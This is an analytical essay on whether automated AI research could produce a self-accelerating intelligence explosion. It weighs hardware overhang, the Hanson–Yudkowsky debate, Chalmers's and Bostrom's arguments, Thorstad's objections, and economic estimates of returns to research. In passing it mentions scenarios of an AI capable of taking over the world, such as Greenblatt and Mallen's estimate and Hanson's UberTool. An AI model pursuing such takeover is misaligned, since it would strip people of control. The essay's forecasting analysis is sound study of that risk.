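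However, Sandberg's serial bottlenecks are a reason to doubt his abrupt take-off. If 10,000 people can't do ten years of research in one year, 10,000 copies of an AI may not be able to either. Phil Trammell similarly argues, in a July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may depend on how well they can divide their work and combine the results. Unlike a human laboratory, an AI company could use some of the extra hardware to make each researcher think faster. But it would still have to wait for experiments, and Chan and colleagues note that a single training run can take three months or more.

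### Why an early take-off might not start slowly

The idea that the first human-level system would use nearly all its makers' hardware is the part of Shulman and Sandberg's argument that fits current AI least well. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the hardware that trained the first AI researcher could run many copies of it as soon as training finished.

For example, Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A cluster that did this in three months would run at about 6 × 10^19 FLOP per second. Carlsmith's middle estimate for a human brain is 10^15 FLOP per second, so the cluster could run about 60,000 AIs that each needed as much computation as a brain. The number would be lower if the chips ran the finished model less efficiently than they trained it, but the cluster could still run many AIs at once.

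Chan and colleagues' estimate is much higher, at about 20 million researchers for OpenAI alone. Their arithmetic is correct, so the result depends on how many tokens OpenAI can produce and how many a day's research takes. They took the method from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which in October 2025 gave a median of 7 million workers and a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to about 300 million.

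Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily output in two ways. The first starts from computing capacity. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for running models, which could perform roughly 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the chips could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second method starts from the roughly 4 billion messages ChatGPT sent each day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for other uses, that comes to 20 trillion tokens. The two methods agree fairly well, so the estimate is probably not far off.

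The number of tokens in a day's work is much less clear. A person thinking at 380 words a minute would get through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would give OpenAI the equivalent of 80 million workers. But on a set of software tasks, GPT-5 used the equivalent of 800,000 to 8 million tokens per working day, which would reduce the number to between 24 million and 2.4 million. Chan and colleagues' figure of 500,000 is the number of tokens models wrote when they attempted research tasks, whether or not they matched an expert. If an AI needed 50 million tokens of reasoning to do an expert's daily work, OpenAI could run 200,000 researchers. If the model were also larger and needed ten times as much compute per token, OpenAI could run 20,000.

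Even 20,000 AI researchers would outnumber the few thousand human researchers at a leading company today. A very large AI workforce therefore seems likely, though "at least millions" is less certain than Chan and colleagues suggest. To reach any of these numbers, OpenAI would have to stop serving its customers. It would also struggle to provide so many researchers with chips for experiments. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s and used about 44% of them to run models. If 20 million AI researchers shared the rest, there would be one chip for every 32 of them.

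The first AI researchers would also become cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues expect that, at the current pace of efficiency improvements, an automated workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years. If algorithms alone improve efficiency threefold a year, as Gundlach estimates, this growth would take a little over four years. Chan and colleagues also report that the price of some AI abilities fell by a factor of 900 in a year, partly because of better hardware. At that rate, the growth would take eight months. An early breakthrough could therefore soon produce many more copies without any new chips.

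Companies currently seem to have little idle hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and demand for AI chips exceeds supply. Chips already in use can also form an overhang, because a company can move them from less valuable work. Greenblatt and Mallen point out that factories could switch from phone chips to AI chips. When they wrote, AI accounted for about 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. A complete switch would have raised the output of AI chips almost sevenfold without any new factories. This reserve shrinks as AI takes a larger share of production.

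A late breakthrough would still allow more copies of the first AI researcher than an early one, but even an early one seems unlikely to start with only a handful. It might if the AI had to reason for an extraordinarily long time to produce each result, because running it would then be the main expense.

### One large insight or thousands of small ones

A late discovery creates an overhang only if it makes a big difference by itself. Just before the last necessary improvement, a company can't afford to run even one copy of the AI. If that improvement cuts the compute needed by 7%, the company can afford barely more than one copy, whereas if it cuts the compute to a thousandth, the company may be able to run up to 1,000. When progress consists of many small improvements, somebody will usually build the AI as soon as it becomes affordable, before much hardware can accumulate.

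Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about how large the important steps are in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a debate that took place mainly on a blog in late 2008. Yudkowsky expected AI to "go foom", meaning one system would become far smarter than anything else within weeks or even hours. Hanson asked his readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results secret until it can take over most of the world's industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

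The closest real example Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to develop better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood very early what computers would be good for, but his tools never made his team radically more productive, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought even seeing modern software wouldn't have helped Engelbart much, because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

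Hanson also listed conditions that help one competitor get far ahead of the others. One is "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Leaks and shared standards have the opposite effect. Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", which is how quickly a competitor's output helps it improve itself. He thought recursivity partly explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. His objection is reasonable, since a better mouse does little to improve the mind of the person who designs the next one. But Engelbart's case still shows that someone can have the main idea and be far from benefiting from it.

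*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares the two men's predictions with later events and finds that Hanson did slightly better. Yudkowsky was right that AI would come before brain emulation, and right to dismiss Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts that Hanson considered promising. Hanson did better on the questions that matter most for take-off. He correctly expected AI designs to become standardised and improvements to spread easily between projects.

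Hanson was also closer to the truth about hardware. He argued that AI succeeds when computers become cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. AlexNet, which began the deep-learning boom in 2012, fits this well. Its ideas were mostly old, but its developers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than they otherwise could have. Yudkowsky had estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Nothing since has refuted this estimate, because it concerns the best possible program rather than the ones people have written. But anyone who expected progress to come from clever programs on small computers would have been surprised by almost all the progress after 2012.

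Paul Christiano expects a gradual take-off. He predicts that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so people would notice that something extraordinary was happening well before the fastest growth began. He argues that if speed, scale or copying makes a human-level AI powerful, it also makes weaker AI useful, so companies will exploit these advantages earlier to compensate for what the weaker systems lack. If he is right, hardware will already be running systems that do parts of an AI researcher's job before any AI can do all of it.

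### A method that needs little computing power

Steven Byrnes's estimate of past algorithmic gains is among the lowest, but he expects a very sudden take-off. In 2025 he predicted that language models would never be able to do things like found a company and build it into a billion-dollar business without human help. He expects someone to discover a different learning algorithm, more like the one in the human cortex. He thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers haven't found yet, because the instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome, and the same basic design that served people on the savannah also let people develop science and build rockets.

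Byrnes guesses that a single gaming chip would be enough to train such an AI and to run it at human speed. Once the new method did anything impressive, he thinks, researchers would need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work, and at most about two calendar years, to reach superintelligence. By contrast, the forecast *AI 2027* estimates that covering the same range will take millions of person-years. Byrnes's estimate is so low because he thinks most of the difficulty comes earlier. Language models acquire many human abilities quickly by imitating human text, but find it harder to go beyond them. A brain-like AI would have to build up its abilities from nothing, and whatever got it to the human level would probably take it further. His model for this is the game-playing program AlphaZero, which needed little extra effort to get from the level of a skilled human to far above it.

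This take-off would not require AI to improve AI. Byrnes expects AI to do so anyway, but he expects this only to shorten an already short period.

Byrnes's hardware estimate of a single gaming chip looks too optimistic unless the brain computes much less than Carlsmith thinks. Carlsmith's middle estimate implies that a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP by the age of 32. One H100 running at its peak would take 16 years to do the same, and 400 would take two weeks if the work divided perfectly. But many companies and universities could get 400 H100s, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact number of chips.

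Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's daily computing power by the brain's, which gave only about 100,000 workers. It says this is 500 times smaller than its main estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only about 70 times larger. The lower figure fits Byrnes's scenario better because the higher one depends on how language models work. If someone discovered a brain-like algorithm tomorrow, one company might be able to run 100,000 human-level AIs immediately. After ten more doublings of its hardware, it could run 100 million.

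Byrnes replies to Christiano that for take-off to be gradual, something must allow the new method to do impressive work but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research, and he can't see what that would be. Slow experiments or a shortage of suitable chips might have that effect. A reader pointed out that an algorithm very unlike current ones might not run well on hardware designed for them, in which case the overhang would be much smaller than it looks.

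Given how much companies spend on AI, it is fair to ask why nobody has found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare, but he lists some inventions that people could have made much earlier, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics that was still open in 2025 despite a $1 million prize. It was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI. The example still shows that an important insight can stay hidden for a long time, but AI's role in the proof casts doubt on Byrnes's view that language models will contribute to the search for a new method only as ordinary research tools, like search engines. If AI can help find the missing insight, hardware may have less time to accumulate.

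### What the record of language models suggests

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, Byrnes describes two views of how quickly researchers perfect a new method. In the first, which he loosely associates with Christiano, they soon get close to the best the method can do with the available data and hardware. In the second, they need thousands of person-years to find a long series of improvements that together make the method many times more efficient. Byrnes holds the first view and uses it to argue for a sudden take-off, because a new method that matures quickly wouldn't need a long period of refinement. He thinks the small gains since the Transformer support this view, but doesn't consider the evidence very strong. If software progress has been as fast as the higher estimates suggest, the record supports the second view instead.

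The Transformer supports both sides of the argument about late breakthroughs. It was a single large insight, as Yudkowsky might have expected, but after researchers found it in 2017, the gains arrived over several years as training runs grew. This is roughly what Christiano would predict for a field with many researchers and a lot of money. If nobody had tried a Transformer until now, developers might have gained its full advantage over older networks, perhaps a factor of 1,000, all at once.

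Reasoning models are a more recent example of a large step. Greenblatt and Mallen cite OpenAI's o1 and o3 as a partial precedent for an algorithmic advance that starts a period of rapid progress. But the gain was closer to 10 times than 1,000 times, it depended on models that were already strong, and DeepSeek appeared to catch up within months. On Hanson's list, leaks and shared designs are the factors that should prevent one project from getting far ahead, and they seem to have done so here.

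A large hardware overhang seems unlikely if AI systems that can do research develop from current language models, because companies already use nearly all their hardware on the best methods they know. An overhang is more plausible if the first such system depends on a method that has no practical use yet.

Greenblatt and Mallen think progress could be fast even without a new method. If AI surpasses the best human experts before 2040, they see about a 60% chance that developers would build an AI capable of taking over the world without first using AI to increase chip production more than tenfold. A reader replied that hardware, spending and algorithms have always grown together, and saw no reason why algorithms should suddenly start improving faster than the others at that level of ability. Greenblatt and Mallen's estimate depends partly on how much research AI could do with existing chips,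 and on whether its discoveries would come faster than the remaining problems got harder.

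## Whether discoveries get harder as knowledge grows

People who expect a Singularity tend to emphasise that past discoveries give researchers tools for making new ones. Sceptics point out that researchers usually make the easy discoveries first, so the remaining ones tend to be harder. Both effects are real, and Premise 5, that the gains from an AI's research outrun the growing difficulty of research, depends on which is larger.

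### Accelerating returns and the complexity brake

Ray Kurzweil, the best-known optimist, describes technology in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) as a process that feeds on itself, because people use the best methods of one period to create those of the next. Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) gives computer design as an example. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but later engineers used computers that worked out many details of the next generation. Kurzweil adds a second feedback loop, in which people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. He argues that the two loops together make the growth rate itself increase.

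Kurzweil's main evidence is the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. This speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The machines used five successive technologies, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected the shrinking of transistors to reach its limit by 2019, but thought another technology would take over, as had happened before.

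The acceleration doesn't seem to have continued. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that compute per dollar has recently grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, doubling roughly every 20 months. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives another reason to be careful with such curves. He notes that the world's population grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and that a famous 1960 model predicted it would become infinite by 2026. By 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

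In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves answered Kurzweil in an article called *The Singularity Isn't Near*. Their central idea, the "complexity brake" (extracted in *Existential risk from AI*), is that the more deeply scientists understand a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves thought that writing the software for a Singularity would require a deep scientific understanding of human cognition, and they saw no sign that brain science was accelerating towards one.

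According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, the article also considers copying a brain and building an equivalent from scratch, and concludes that neither will produce human-level AI by 2045. AI Impacts objects that the argument is too qualitative to support a date. Even if progress is slow and much work remains, we can't tell whether researchers will succeed before 2045 without estimating both the rate of progress and the amount of work left.

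A week later, in *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in Kurzweil's 2005 book. This complaint doesn't answer the complexity brake, but the 2001 essay gives a partial answer, which is that people switch to another method when one has exhausted its potential. Computing has gone through four such switches, though this doesn't guarantee that a better method will be available next time.

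Experience since 2011 counts against Allen and Greaves on one important point. Developers did not need a deep understanding of cognition to build AI systems that write most of their companies' code, because they could train the systems instead. The complexity brake may describe neuroscience well but have little bearing on AI.

### The cost of steady progress

Kurzweil counts growing resources as part of the law of accelerating returns. Economists are more inclined to count them as its price. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it takes to keep a technology improving at the same rate. Their measure is

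research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers, so a pay rise doesn't count as extra research.

Bloom and colleagues' best example is Moore's law. The density of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, or grew around 35% a year. But keeping up this pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell to less than one-eighteenth of its earlier level. The 2017 working version of their paper also gives figures for other fields.

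| What research improves | Yearly fall in research productivity |
| --- | --- |
| Density of computer chips | 6.8% |
| Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | about 5% |
| Deaths from cancer and heart disease | about 5% |
| Individual companies | about 10% on average |
| The US economy since the 1930s | 5.1% |

Progress can stay steady while research productivity falls, because growth is productivity multiplied by the number of researchers. Eighteen times as many researchers, each one-eighteenth as productive, improve chips exactly as fast as before. Chip research grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while chip density doubled about 21 times, so each doubling took roughly 14% more research than the one before. If chip companies had stopped adding researchers at some point, the next ten doublings would have taken about 39 years instead of 20.

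Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and later discoveries, like the remaining fish, are harder to reach. In the 1950s, companies produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. In the 2000s, they produced less than one. Researchers also have more to learn before they can contribute. Bloom and colleagues cite evidence that inventors are now older when they first patent something and work in larger teams. AI could help a great deal with the learning because it can hold far more knowledge than a person, but Thorstad argues that it can't replenish the supply of easy discoveries.

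Research productivity for the whole economy has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. Research effort has risen by a factor of 23 over the same period, and slower economic growth accounts for less than a factor of 2 in the decline. This suggests that research is getting harder overall, not just within each field. If moving to new fields, as people moved from steam to electricity and then to semiconductors, made up for the growing difficulty within each one, productivity for the whole economy should have stayed level.

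Some economists dispute what these figures mean. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argues that exponential growth is an odd thing to expect in the first place. After a chip's density has doubled 25 times, the next doubling adds about 33 million times as many transistors as the first did, so it is not surprising if it takes more people. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

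Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, report that American companies get more patents for their research spending than they used to. Patents are still associated with higher productivity about as strongly as before, but the growth that patents don't explain has declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find* similarly suggests that ideas may just have become harder to sell. If so, an AI company would be less affected than most, because it can use a better algorithm without selling it. But difficulty selling ideas can't explain the decline in the productivity of chip research, because Bloom and colleagues measured improvements in the technology itself.

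*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that ideas do get harder to find, but people also get better at finding them. Growth has accelerated through most of history, which means that people have mostly improved faster than ideas have become harder to find. The slowdown of the past fifty years or so is the exception. This long-run record is encouraging for Kurzweil's side, though much of the improvement came from having more people looking for ideas.

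### When the researchers run on what they improve

Companies had to hire more chip researchers because better chips did not produce them. If AI systems did the research, each doubling in chip performance would let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same number of chips, or run the same ones twice as fast. The next doubling would need only about 14% more work than the last.

In the simple argument for a Singularity, each doubling of speed takes the same amount of work, and speed becomes infinite within four years. If each doubling takes 14% more work than the last, reaching infinite speed still takes only about 4.7 years. On this arithmetic, the 18-fold rise in chip researchers, which sceptics often cite, would hardly delay the Singularity.

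The calculation is far too simple to be a forecast because it treats research labour as the only input, when chip companies also need factories and experiments. Thorstad points out that a single bottleneck can slow growth. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the remaining tenth doesn't speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast.

Thorstad also points out that even a mild fall in research productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement, but the AI's capacity for research compounds as well. After ten doublings, a further doubling would take about 3.7 times as much work, but the AI would be working 1,024 times as fast. Research can therefore get harder forever without stopping an explosion if the AI's capacity grows faster than the difficulty.

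### Does a better designer design a better designer?

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the most careful version of Good's argument. It has three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

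Each premise assumes that no disaster, decision not to build the AI, or other obstacle prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities. Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without any intelligence of its own. The second premise relies on the idea that people will probably build the first human-level AI by a method they can extend. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't easily improve that method to produce geniuses. Developers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer.

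The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If an AI is 10% more intelligent than its designers, it can design one 10% more intelligent than itself, which can do the same. At this rate, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. The thesis has to hold for only one kind of AI, and only for long enough to support the premise.

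Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. If a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started. Ramez Naam's *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* has a similar example, in which the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one 40% more intelligent than itself. This second AI could improve on itself by only 19%, and the series would at most double the first AI's intelligence.

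Naam's figures fit a model in which every AI spends the same amount of time designing its successor from scratch. Real researchers build on their predecessors' findings. If the AIs did too, their work would accumulate across generations. If difficulty still rose with the square of intelligence, their intelligence would then keep rising at a constant rate, without accelerating.

Chalmers answers the worry about diminishing returns with an example. The difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, but Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns would stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. The example also treats intelligence and design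 ability as the same thing. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers.

These objections seem right to me. Chalmers also has a better reply that does not depend on the proportionality thesis. He says that a limited increase in intelligence combined with a large increase in speed would have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion.

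### Reinvested thought

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asks how much further an AI improves when it puts its improvements back into research. He compares this with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes.

The nuclear chain reaction grew slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. The neutrons released immediately gave a multiplication factor of only 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. If they alone had given 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI research, software gives fast returns, like the immediate neutrons, and hardware gives slow ones, like the delayed neutrons.

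Yudkowsky sketches three possible outcomes, one of which is an "intelligence fizzle", where each improvement leads to less than one more. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computation for equal gains, so an AI that does w units of work might get a return of only log(w). In that case, millions of artificial von Neumanns would achieve little more than a single one. With logarithms to base 10, a million units of work would return 6 units, and repeating the process with those 6 added to the million would return 6.000003.

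In an "intelligence combustion", each improvement leads to slightly more than one further improvement, as it has in the world economy, and AI gradually raises the rate of growth. In an "intelligence explosion", the returns are large and fast. Yudkowsky thinks this outcome is more likely, partly because of human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so evolution doesn't seem to have faced steeply diminishing returns. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, but an AI could do the equivalent.

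The evolutionary argument has the same weakness that Thorstad finds in Chalmers's Turing example. It draws on one stretch of history that ends at the human level, so it provides little evidence about returns beyond that level. The reinvestment argument is stronger because it gives a reason AI might differ from every earlier technology, but it doesn't show how large the returns would be.

### Effort and resistance

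In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom puts the problem into an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving an AI. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to increase the AI's intelligence by one unit. If an AI does its own design work, and its optimization power is proportional to its intelligence I, then constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth. Growth can be faster than that only if recalcitrance falls. Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance equals 1/I, so the AI's own effort raises its intelligence at a rate proportional to I divided by 1/I, or I².

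In the example Thorstad reports, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. These numbers fit a case in which people keep working at a constant rate and the AI, whose intelligence starts at 1, initially contributes as much as they do:

dI/dt = k(1 + I)I

The 1 represents people's effort, and k is set so that people alone would double the AI's intelligence every 18 months. If the AI helps, its intelligence goes to infinity in 18 months.

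Bostrom uses Moore's law and advances in software to support the assumption that recalcitrance, the effort needed to add a unit of capacity, falls as capacity grows. If capacity doubled every 18 months while effort stayed roughly constant, each doubling added twice as much capacity as the one before, so the effort per added unit roughly halved each time.

Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, because chip research needed 18 times as many people by the end, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising. He is right about the effort, but his conclusion doesn't follow on Bostrom's definition of recalcitrance, which is the effort per unit of improvement. Bloom and colleagues measure the effort per doubling instead. Chip density grew about 3 million-fold while the effort grew 18-fold, so the effort per added transistor fell to roughly 1/165,000 of its starting level. If we correct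 Bostrom's assumption of constant effort and treat chip density as intelligence (I), recalcitrance still falls, at about 1/I^0.8 instead of 1/I, and growth is still faster than exponential.

Thorstad's stronger objection is that chip density isn't intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in compute brought at best linear gains in performance. If every doubling of hardware adds the same amount of intelligence, each additional unit takes 14% more effort than the last, and growth in Bostrom's model eventually slows.

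However, whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale. On the Elo scale used to rate chess and Go players, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years is improving linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Chalmers had anticipated this difficulty, noting that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one.

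If a Singularity means self-sustaining progress, the amount of research AI systems can do matters more than their intelligence, and running more copies increases that amount. Thorstad set out to criticise the hypothesis that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. His objection is therefore more damaging to that hypothesis than to the claim that AI research could keep accelerating.

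Bostrom also gives five reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Thorstad finds three plausible but weak. Developers could improve the first brain emulations, train an AI on more text or give it more hardware, but none of these seems enough for a sustained explosion. The other two are that a single software insight might produce superintelligence, and that AI might start to improve rapidly once its general reasoning is good enough. Thorstad considers these restatements of the hope that an explosion will happen. Bostrom's equation is still useful for organising the question, but it doesn't provide the missing evidence about recalcitrance.

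### Which premises the objections affect

Few of these objections count against the claim that knowledge lowers the entry requirement. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, and disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. Allen and Greaves do address the entry requirement. If the complexity brake applies to AI, the necessary insights will come slowly, so the requirement will fall slowly, but it won't rise.

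Falling research productivity has a similar effect. The entry requirement has fallen quickly in years when companies hired many more AI researchers, and it would probably fall more slowly if that hiring stopped.

If two of Thorstad's objections are right, better algorithms matter more for reaching the entry requirement. He expects physical limits to slow the improvement of chips, whose transistors are already about ten times the diameter of an atom. If hardware stops getting cheaper, developers will depend more on algorithms to make an AI researcher affordable. They will also depend more on algorithms if, as he objects, more compute brings only small gains in ability, because reaching a researcher's level by compute alone would then be extremely expensive.

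Almost all the objections concern compounding, and the most serious are bottlenecks and diminishing returns. Later work has answered the objection about diminishing returns mainly by including them in the calculation. Thorstad himself notes that Tom Davidson and David Roodman had done so by 2021, and the 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues does the same. To refute these models, a sceptic therefore has to argue that the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

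Thorstad's most general objection is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This seems fair for the claim that AI will become thousands of times more intelligent than people, and the arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom don't meet that standard. The objection has less force against the claim that AI could make research several times faster for a few years before the remaining problems became too hard.

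## When AI research would accelerate by itself

To compare the growing difficulty of research with the growing supply of AI researchers, economists use an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe the growth of whole economies. Whitfill and Wu's model of research compute is one version of it, and a simpler version is enough to derive the self-sustaining condition:

dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

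Here A is the quality of AI software, R is the research effort that goes into improving it, and θ sets the overall speed. The exponent λ, as before, allows for researchers getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the speed of progress. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software:

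growth rate = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

With a constant number of human researchers, R stays the same, so the growth rate falls as A rises. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Putting A in place of R, and combining the constants into k, gives

growth rate = k × A^(λ−β)

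The growth rate now rises with A if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Economists usually write the condition for rising growth as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research. Ord uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but it also exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.

r is the number of times software quality doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles once. If λ is 1, each doubling of quality therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. When r is 1, that is twice as much, which exactly cancels the doubling of the AI workforce. Chip research had an r of about 5, because density doubled 21 times while research effort doubled about 4.2 times.

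### A worked example

Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling after full automation takes six months. If r is 1.2, the second doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the first, but twice as many AI researchers are working on it, so it takes 0.89 times as long, or a little over five months. Each later doubling also takes 0.89 times as long as the one before, so the infinite series adds up to 6/(1 − 0.89), or about 55 months. If r is 0.8, the second doubling takes 2.38 times as much research and 1.19 times as long as the first, and progress keeps slowing.

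| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Improvement after three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 21-fold |
| 1 | the same | 64-fold |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 590-fold |

These three cases would look similar at first. After a year, the software would be 3.6 times better at r = 0.8 and 4.4 times better at r = 1.2, a difference too small to detect with today's measurements.

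The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but λ affects how quickly. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 1.2, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the one before, and the series ends after about 107 months instead of 55.

Progress can also be very fast when r is below 1, because full automation would greatly increase research effort all at once. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example where r is 0.7, the first doubling takes a month, and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in ten months, which the paper compares very roughly to a year of current progress from hardware and software together. Progress would then slow down, but by that time AI might already be far better than people at research.

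### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r before full automation. If software and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. A field whose software doubles every year while its research effort doubles every two years has an r of 2.

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho applied this idea to several kinds of software in 2024, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises their results. The best data came from the chess program Stockfish, whose developers work in public and test every proposed change, so the number of tests is a good record of research effort. The developers also estimate how much each new version improves the program's playing strength, and the researchers converted those gains into equivalent amounts of computing power. They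 estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is just below the threshold, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true value could be above it.

For image recognition, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, the researchers had only an average rate of improvement and a count of the people publishing in each field. The four median estimates ranged from 1.1 to 3.5, but none was statistically distinguishable from 1. By comparison, estimates for the whole US economy are around 0.3.

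Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published new estimates in 2025, including one for language models. Tadepalli reports central values of 1.26 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models. The language-model estimate is the most relevant to current AI, and its 90% interval lies above 1. Chan and colleagues average the results from image recognition, language models and reinforcement learning to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. With these values, if software now doubles every 4.5 months, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last, and progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

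However, a λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, as if researchers helped each other rather than getting in each other's way. With the same r, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months if λ were 1 and six years if λ were 0.3. Even someone who knew r exactly could therefore be very wrong about the speed of the take-off.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, starts from the 2024 estimate for image recognition and adjusts it to the conditions of an explosion. The calculation shows how much depends on judgement:

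| Adjustment | Value of r afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Starting estimate, from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger hardware opens up new kinds of algorithm | 1.7 |
| Researchers use up some of the easier discoveries by 2030 | 1.2 |

The result would be about 0.6 without the upward adjustments, even before the last step, and 4 without the downward ones. The adjustment for capability is especially uncertain because it rests on a guess, drawn partly from toy experiments and studies of human productivity, that doubling training efficiency helps research as much as doubling the number of AI researchers twice.

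The published estimates cluster fairly close to 1:

| Source | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Stockfish | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
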